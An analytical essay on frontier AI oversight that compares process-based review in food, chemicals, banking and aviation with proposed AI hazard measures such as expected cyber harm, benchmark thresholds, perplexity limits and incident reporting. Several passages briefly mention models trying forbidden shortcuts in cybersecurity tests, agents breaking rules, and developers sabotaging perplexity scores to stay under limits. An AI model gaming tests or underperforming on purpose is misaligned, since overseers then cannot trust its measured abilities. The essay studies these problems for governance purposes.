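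The choice of benchmark matters as much as the weights. Stelling and colleagues chose theirs from industries such as nuclear power and aviation because they thought the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. Someone who thought AI was about as dangerous as office software would have chosen a less demanding benchmark, and the same 12 frameworks would have scored much higher. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree can recalculate the results. An international team would have to agree on its weights and benchmark before the visit, and governments that disagree about how much AI risk to accept would probably disagree about those too.

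## What process-based review achieved in other fields

Regulators of food, chemicals and banking adopted process standards decades before AI developers had any. Some also recorded whether the harm they were trying to reduce fell.

### When process rules should work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when regulators should require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them. The paper calls this approach "management-based regulation" and treats it as one type of process standard. If a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it has the simpler option of setting a limit and letting firms decide how to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can instead require them all to install the same equipment. Requiring plans makes most sense where neither condition holds, because each firm then knows far more about its own risks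 than the regulator does.

AI fits this description fairly well. Evaluators can't yet convert a test score into an amount of harm, and a safeguard that suits this year's models may not work on next year's.

The firm also has to want to find its hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would benefit the firm by $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less. But planning may also have a 10% chance of revealing a change that helps only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The firm then loses $100,000 on average, even before paying for the planning, so it has good reason not to look. An AI developer has the same reason not to look if its framework requires expensive safeguards whenever a test finds a dangerous ability.

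Process rules should therefore fail when the regulator can't check the firm's work. Firms will write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator can't judge the analysis, and they won't carry the plans out if the regulator can't see what happens afterwards. They can also leave out hazards that an inspector would never spot, which are the ones where the firm's expertise is most valuable. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that regulators who find it hard to measure harm may find it hard to say what good management is, which applies directly to AI.

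The American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, so approving every plan in advance would be too expensive. Because there are few frontier AI developers, a review team could read all of their plans before they took effect.

### Salmonella in American meat plants

American meat inspectors traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit at each point (such as a minimum cooking temperature) and keep records. The department also set standards for Salmonella and E. coli and tested samples of meat. Testing alone wasn't enough because the department could take only a limited number of samples, and meat sometimes had to leave the plant before the results came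 back.

Compliance with the planning rule was poor. The department examined 47 plants closely in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete hazard analysis. Its inspectors were present at every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans. Reviewers of AI companies would have to work much faster, because developers revise their policies often.

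Salmonella fell anyway, by about 10% to 60% depending on the type of meat. The combined rate of illness from seven types of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these figures don't control for other causes. Even if the department's programme caused the improvement, the figures can't separate the effects of the planning rule from those of the bacterial standards, because the two arrived together. Nearly all the closely examined plants had defective plans, which is some reason to give the bacterial standards much of the credit.

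In this case, process rules did not delay outcome measures. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Salmonella standard exceeded the department's authority, partly because it counted contamination already on the raw meat when the meat reached the plant. An AI developer could similarly object to a measure that counted harm an attacker could have done with a competitor's model.

Food regulators also get constant feedback. Unsafe food causes an estimated 76 million illnesses a year in the United States, so regulators can see within a few years whether the number is falling. AI developers have comparable data on some minor misbehaviour, such as how often models try forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. A developer could quickly find out whether a new procedure reduced that rate, but not whether it made attacks with engineered viruses less likely, because there is no series of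 small attacks to count.

### State rules on toxic chemicals

Massachusetts required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. This can work if a firm that studies the problem discovers that using less would save it money. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state claimed that the law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in releases. However, many other New England states also did better than the national average without comparable programmes.

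Comparing states over time is a better test. Fourteen states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals, and *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses this variation in policy to evaluate the rules. In a hypothetical case, plants in states with a rule cut their releases by 40%, while plants elsewhere cut theirs by 25% over the same years. The 25% reflects causes that operated everywhere, such as cleaner equipment. The rule's estimated effect is the other 15 percentage points, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

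*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* took a similar approach, using differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and what the programmes contained. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases from individual plants. This evidence is much better than the before-and-after figures for Salmonella. However, Coglianese and Nash (2006) write in *Management-Based Strategies* that there are relatively few empirical studies of this kind of rule.

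Such a study would be hard to run on frontier AI because it would need a yearly figure for the harm from each developer and a comparison group of similar developers that the rules did not cover. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one state's law can apply to several of them at once. The incentives also differ. A factory that uses fewer chemicals spends less on them, but an AI company that delays a release to improve its safeguards mostly loses money.

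### Chemical accidents

In 1984 an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The US workplace safety regulator responded in 1992 with a rule that requires firms to work out what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. This case is closer to catastrophic AI risk, because major accidents are rare and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

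The evidence that the rule worked is correspondingly thin. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that safety practices improved, but the rule required better practices only as a means to its intended result. They also cite a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997, though half of that decade came before the rule.

The process rule did not quickly lead to an outcome measure either. Eleven years after the regulator adopted the rule, Coglianese and Lazer still knew of no simple test for safe handling. Process review of AI could likewise continue for a long time without producing the measures that would replace it.

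### How money-laundering reviews added outcomes

The Financial Action Task Force, or FATF, is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its reviews are the closest precedent for a peer review that began with process and added outcomes later. Experts from several governments compare another country's arrangements with 40 recommendations. They originally graded laws and procedures. In the round that began in 2013, they added 11 ratings of effectiveness, on a scale from low to high. One of these ratings covers whether a country understands its money laundering risks and acts on them.

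FATF (2022) published the results for the first 120 countries and territories. The table shows the share rated satisfactory, meaning "compliant" or "largely compliant" for laws and "high" or "substantial" for effectiveness. The first three rows are averages over all the ratings.

| Group or subject | Laws and procedures | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Countries that belong only to FATF's regional sister bodies | 73% | 14% |
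| All 120 | 76% | 21% |
| All 120, on who really owns companies | 52% | 9% |

The reviews seem to have been effective at getting laws changed. The overall figure rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%. But FATF complains that many countries still take a "tick box" approach and do not focus on results. The timing of countries' risk assessments suggests the same, since nearly two thirds of a sample of 59 countries had completed theirs within a year of the reviewers' visit, which left little time to act on the findings.

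FATF's figures probably exaggerate the gap. FATF updated its ratings for laws when countries later reported improvements, but the effectiveness ratings all date from the original reviews, so they don't reflect later improvements in enforcement. The updates raised the share of satisfactory ratings on the recommendation about assessing risk from about half to 75%.

It's also hard to tell whether the reviews reduced money laundering, because there are no separate effectiveness ratings from before 2013 to compare with. FATF members did much better than the other countries, and many of the regional bodies are newer and have completed fewer rounds of reviews. The gap could exist because reviews gradually improve enforcement, but FATF members also tend to have larger economies and financial sectors, so they may have been better at enforcement from the start.

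The early reviews may have both helped and delayed the move to judging outcomes. They encouraged countries to pass laws and set up the agencies whose results later reviewers could judge. They also let a government earn good grades for years without showing results. The effectiveness ratings did not require a common measure of how much money criminals launder. A "substantial" rating means that, in the reviewers' judgement, a country achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs only moderate improvements. Some of the outcomes, such as understanding risk, are partly about process.

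FATF can also put pressure on countries, unlike the IAEA's review missions. A country may face closer monitoring and a public warning if it has 20 or more poor ratings for its laws, or the lowest effectiveness rating on at least 6 of the 11 outcomes. FATF has publicly identified more than 80 countries and territories, and over 60 of them made the necessary changes and left the list. According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, the current method, amended in December 2025, still covers laws and effectiveness.

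AI reviewers would face a similar problem of hidden harm, since much of the evidence of an incident may be in the developer's own logs. They could probably rate how well a developer catches ordinary misuse, much as FATF's reviewers look at investigations and confiscated money. They would have far less evidence for rating how well it catches catastrophic misuse. Reviewers can be fairly sure that police are missing something in a country with no convictions for money laundering, but a developer may never have caught anyone planning a biological attack because nobody has tried.

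### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed and met a very hot pipe. The aerospace company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

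Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the safety case failed. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell the ministry how many. One of them was hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, which the ministry's team later rated "Tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading the reports. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

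An auditor who checked only that the documents existed and that an independent adviser had approved them would have found nothing wrong. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave listed "audits of process only" among the faults of such safety cases. Counting the hazards still open would have given an auditor good reason to withhold approval, even without an estimate of how likely a fire was. A risk criterion alone would not have saved the aircraft, because "tolerable" was already a judgement about acceptable risk, and the ministry's team made it without understanding the hazard.

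Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases". In a later statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, now lists the faults of the Nimrod safety case in its guide for inspectors.

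We can't tell from one failure how many accidents safety cases have prevented, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. *Safety Cases*, a paper on what it calls an "impending crisis", found very little research on whether safety cases work. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack of evidence that they are effective in regulatory oversight.

The Nimrod also had the frequent small failures that catastrophic AI risk mostly lacks, but they didn't help. Engineers had known about fuel leaks since the 1970s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". Small failures are useful only if somebody connects them to the larger hazard, which may be harder in AI. Engineers who find a leaking fuel coupling in one Nimrod can inspect the same coupling in all the others, but a developer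 that catches one of its agents breaking the rules may not be able to find the cause inside the model or predict whether the next model will do the same.

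## Proposals for common AI hazard measures

Researchers and companies proposed several common measures of AI hazard in 2026 alone, whereas American regulators applied process rules to chemical plants for more than a decade without finding a simple test of safe handling. Some of the AI measures would convert a model's abilities into a yearly amount of harm, some would set one minimum threshold on a shared test, and others would track a single number, such as how well a model predicts text.

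### Converting ability into expected harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm a model would add. To compare them, Anterola and colleagues translate both into expected harm per year. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and add up the difference the model makes to each:

> added harm = sum over all types of attack of (N × P × h with the model − N × P × h without it)

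The measure is calculated from the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage per success (h). The result is then multiplied by an exposure factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, where anyone can sign up and use the model over the internet. It is 2 if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. It is close to zero if only the developer's staff can use the model.

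Their worked example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, in a world where cybercrime already does $500 billion of damage a year. For phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and do $10,000 of damage each, for a total of $80 billion. The model adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, causing another $19.2 billion of damage (16 million × 0.12 × $10,000). The table combines their ten types into four groups.

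| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by the model under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at larger companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, software suppliers, infrastructure and states | $90 billion | $0.3 billion |
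| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

If reviewers would accept at most $1 billion of added harm a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion. The estimate of total cybercrime has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the results scale with it:

| Cybercrime without AI | Added harm under public access | Highest exposure that keeps added harm to $1 billion |
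|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

The exposure target may be the most useful part of the method, because auditors could try to measure its inputs. Anterola and colleagues multiply the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often monitoring misses them. They then add an allowance for leaks, such as stolen accounts. Suppose 10% of attackers get past Corvane's identity checks, keep 80% of the ability and half the speed, and go undetected 30% of the time. Exposure is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.2%. If leaks add another 0.5%, the total is 1.7%, slightly above Corvane's 1.5% target.

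### How far to trust the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues say that the inputs are their own estimates. They chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the exposure factors. They estimate that a "trusted access" programme, which admits only vetted customers, would leave $320 million of added harm. This estimate assumes an exposure of 0.9% for attacks on larger companies. At 5%, the total would be slightly over $1 billion and the programme would fail.

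They also compare a yearly total with California's $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from the first two groups in the table, where no successful attack does more than about $550,000 of damage. A model could therefore far exceed $1 billion a year without creating the kind of risk the law describes.

The example applies the model's higher success rates only to the extra attempts, an assumption that matters almost as much as the baseline. If the criminals behind the original 80 million phishing attempts also used the model, all 96 million attempts would succeed 12% of the time, and the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Making the same change in the first three groups raises the total to about $164 billion and lowers the permitted exposure to 0.6%. However, the example also leaves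 out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three quarters of the added harm in the first two groups, the original total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The simulated network attack has little influence on the result. Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 runs, so Anterola and colleagues use a 60% success rate for attacks on larger companies. But by their method, a model that completed no runs would still add $49.9 billion. They also estimated the same success rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% figure. The method is far too imprecise to justify reporting the total to three digits, as $67.9 billion.

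The estimated harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit under all of these assumptions, so that conclusion is more certain than the individual estimates. This is largely because the limit is strict, at only 0.2% of the baseline. The American nuclear safety goals also allow a small share of existing risk, 0.1%. The NRC adopted that share after public comment and workshops, but nobody has decided that 0.2% of cybercrime is the right amount for an AI model to add.

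### A minimum threshold tied to a test

Reviewers could avoid the dollar figures by tying a threshold to a test. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which every developer would have to meet and any developer could make stricter. Their lowest cyber threshold uses "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole attack with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed harness and a number of runs chosen in advance. They argue that going from no completions to some is a real change in ability and is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate such as 5%.

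The rule uses the exact 95% interval to keep the decision from depending on one noisy run. A model crosses the threshold when the lower end of its interval is above zero. But the lower end is exactly zero with no completions and above zero with even one, however many runs there are. With one completion in n runs, it is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is about 0.25% for ten runs. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one completion, and it gives no protection against a lucky run.

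One completion may still be a reasonable trigger, because a model that lacked the ability would be very unlikely to complete 32 steps by accident, and a real attacker can try again after a failure. The more serious problem is that the outcome depends on the number of runs, which Anterola and colleagues don't specify. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A model with a 10% success rate would stay below the threshold in 35% of ten-run tests and 59% of five-run tests, so developers would have a reason to argue for fewer runs.

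Guarding against luck would require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive value. If that value were 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5, which Anterola and colleagues list with two completions, would stay below the threshold, while Mythos Preview, with six, would still cross it.

The releases of April 2026 are a good argument for a common minimum. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High level, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold and so required nothing. The proposed rule would have applied to both models.

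A minimum threshold also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model can finish the simulated attack, the rule still obliges newcomers to add safeguards, but it can't show which of the leading models is more dangerous. Anterola and colleagues plan higher thresholds for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. They note that AI systems can already find large numbers of such flaws in open-source software.

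### Why biology has no number yet

The same formula works in principle for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues could not supply values for it. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against victim surveys and breach records, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and any casualty figure is hypothetical.

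Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of core damage, which is also rare, from the frequencies of more common failures. Anterola and colleagues likewise divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. AI models help most with stages that depend on information and less with those that depend on physical materials or hands-on skill, so the latter stages might keep the overall risk low. If a model raised the chance of success at a planning stage from 50% to 100%, but a laboratory stage still succeeded only 1% of the time, the overall chance would double but remain at most 1%.

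This reassurance has limits, because an attacker may have several ways through a stage. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one works, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the risk. Laboratory automation may also turn problems of manual skill into problems of information. The comparison with nuclear power does not hold for the inputs, because a pump's failure rate comes from maintenance records, while the probabilities for most of these stages come from expert judgement that nobody can check against past attacks.

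Tests cover parts of the chain. Models score at or near the maximum on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps experts, come closest to covering the whole chain. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The results came without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Outsiders also can't repeat the trials.

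Anterola and colleagues offer only a specification for a threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at the stages that hold attackers back, and a computer would combine these estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model might meet the threshold if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the scenarios. The estimates needed for this don't exist yet. A team could use today's biology tests as the threshold instead, but these mostly measure the stages where extra help matters least.

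### Measuring faster AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make many dangers worse at once, so there is no single chain of events to model. Anterola and colleagues instead measure the speed of progress. OpenAI's threshold is roughly five times the 2024 rate of progress, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate over a year, if automation is plausibly the cause. Anterola and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed both produce one extra year of progress. Their common threshold is at least five times the trend for at least three months.

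They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their example uses Anthropic's own version of the index:

- **Trend:** from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.
- **Recent progress:** from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.
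- **Result:** 43.6 ÷ 16.4 is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview does not cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

The trend must come from a fixed period. If analysts kept updating it, a steady acceleration would raise the trend as well, and the ratio might never reach five.

The claimed equivalence fails for a long, moderate acceleration. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress. If automation was the likely cause, the company would be well past Anthropic's threshold, but it would never cross the common threshold, which requires a factor of five. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum that all three companies can accept, so some leniency is deliberate. Reviewers still should not take a factor of 2.7 to mean that little has changed.

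A developer could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, unless auditors can test models before the public sees them. The index also can't distinguish automation from other causes of faster progress, such as a larger supply of chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences whatever the cause.

### Training compute

European and Californian law already use a single number, training compute, to decide which models to cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is between the European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian threshold of 10^26.

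Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, without agreeing on a test or the software for running it, so it is a convenient way to decide which companies a law should cover. But it measures the effort that went into a model, which predicts general ability rather than any particular hazard. Suppose Corvane trains two models with equal compute but removes all virology from the training text of one. The models could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a biological weapon.

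Compute also becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If each year developers needed only a third of the compute they needed the year before for the same result, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds. Legislators could lower the thresholds every year, but the thresholds would then cover more and more small developers. The training figure also excludes the compute used to run a model, and using more of it can raise test scores considerably.

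### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what training achieves rather than how much computing it takes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 2 becomes about 0.69.

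The scores are for base models, which have finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki sees later methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that this stage produces. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. The proposed "common limits" would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

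Uncertainty about what will emerge is a good argument for measuring general ability. Estimating expected harm requires a list of attacks, and a threshold on a network test covers only network attacks. A general measure could give warning before anyone had identified the hazard, though it would not show what to prepare for. O’Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show what it will do as an agent with access to other software, and would rather test that behaviour in isolated environments.

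OpenAI's record supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the published perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the rise in OpenAI's scores on practice break-ins in 2025. Perplexity has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, but the scores are based on a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

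Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total log score of 104. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its log-perplexity is 104 ÷ 130, or 0.80. If the other divides it into 200 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.52, so it seems much better even though it predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference in this example, but developers would still need to agree on which text to use.

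A company close to a perplexity limit would have a reason to cheat by making its model look worse, whereas companies normally want high benchmark scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen the score while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, although a developer could deliberately sabotage its score on a known text. An outside body could make this harder by keeping the text secret, but this would not address the later stages of training, which both consider a serious gap.

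Perplexity might work better as a published measure than as a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase proposes that other developers release their scores even if nobody can yet compare them across companies, because the trend within one company is informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed the release and called perplexity a natural basis for limits. Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative.

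OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed perplexity on 30 November as their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their post also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

### Common measures for incidents

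Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed measuring events that have already happened. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects for the standards:

- how fast AI is progressing towards improving itself, and how much research AI systems do autonomously inside a company;
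- human oversight, including which automated research should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

Curi reports that an OpenAI official told Axios the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in public use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a scale that applied only to released products would have excluded it.

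Severity levels would let reviewers compare two incidents, as the nuclear event scale does, but incident counts would be a poor way to compare companies. Suppose Corvane monitors all of its agents and reports 40 incidents in a year, while a competitor monitors a tenth of its agents and reports 6. If both monitors are equally good and the competitor's sample is typical, the competitor would have reported about 60 incidents if it had monitored all of its agents. Reports would need to include how much activity the company monitored. Otherwise, the standard would reward companies for monitoring less.

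OpenAI said that each government would decide whether to put the international standards into law, and that the standards would be neither licences nor mandatory reviews before release. Earlier in September, it had asked Congress for stricter domestic rules requiring independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

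### Who chooses the limit

Governments have responded more with agreements to talk and calls for thresholds than with hazard measures. For example, the incident channel between the United States and China still had no public threshold for alerts in mid-November. Altman says developers agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards, and suggests that perplexity could help.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, brought together 170 countries. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argues that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. It also proposes that the UN compile a common safety baseline from existing documents, such as the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and ISO standards. Those documents mostly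 cover principles and process, so the baseline could be ready long before the thresholds are agreed.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also cite a warning to G20 finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Many institutions depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so attackers who exploit one weakness could do damage that spreads quickly. None of the proposed measures would capture this risk well. A model used by three thousand banks would pose a very different risk to the financial system than one used by three, even if both had the same perplexity and the same score on a network test.

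Even a perfect measure would not determine how much risk to accept. A government that badly wants cheap AI for its hospitals might accept $5 billion of added cybercrime, while one whose banks have just been attacked repeatedly might refuse $500 million, even if they agreed on the estimates. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this limit of perplexity by leaving society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

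Society may have little part in the technical work. OpenAI wants standards to be set through CAISI (the American institute) and national industry bodies, in consultation with independent experts and academics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Under Starr's division of labour, such a body could reasonably decide how to count tokens or grade an incident, but elected governments would have to choose the limit.
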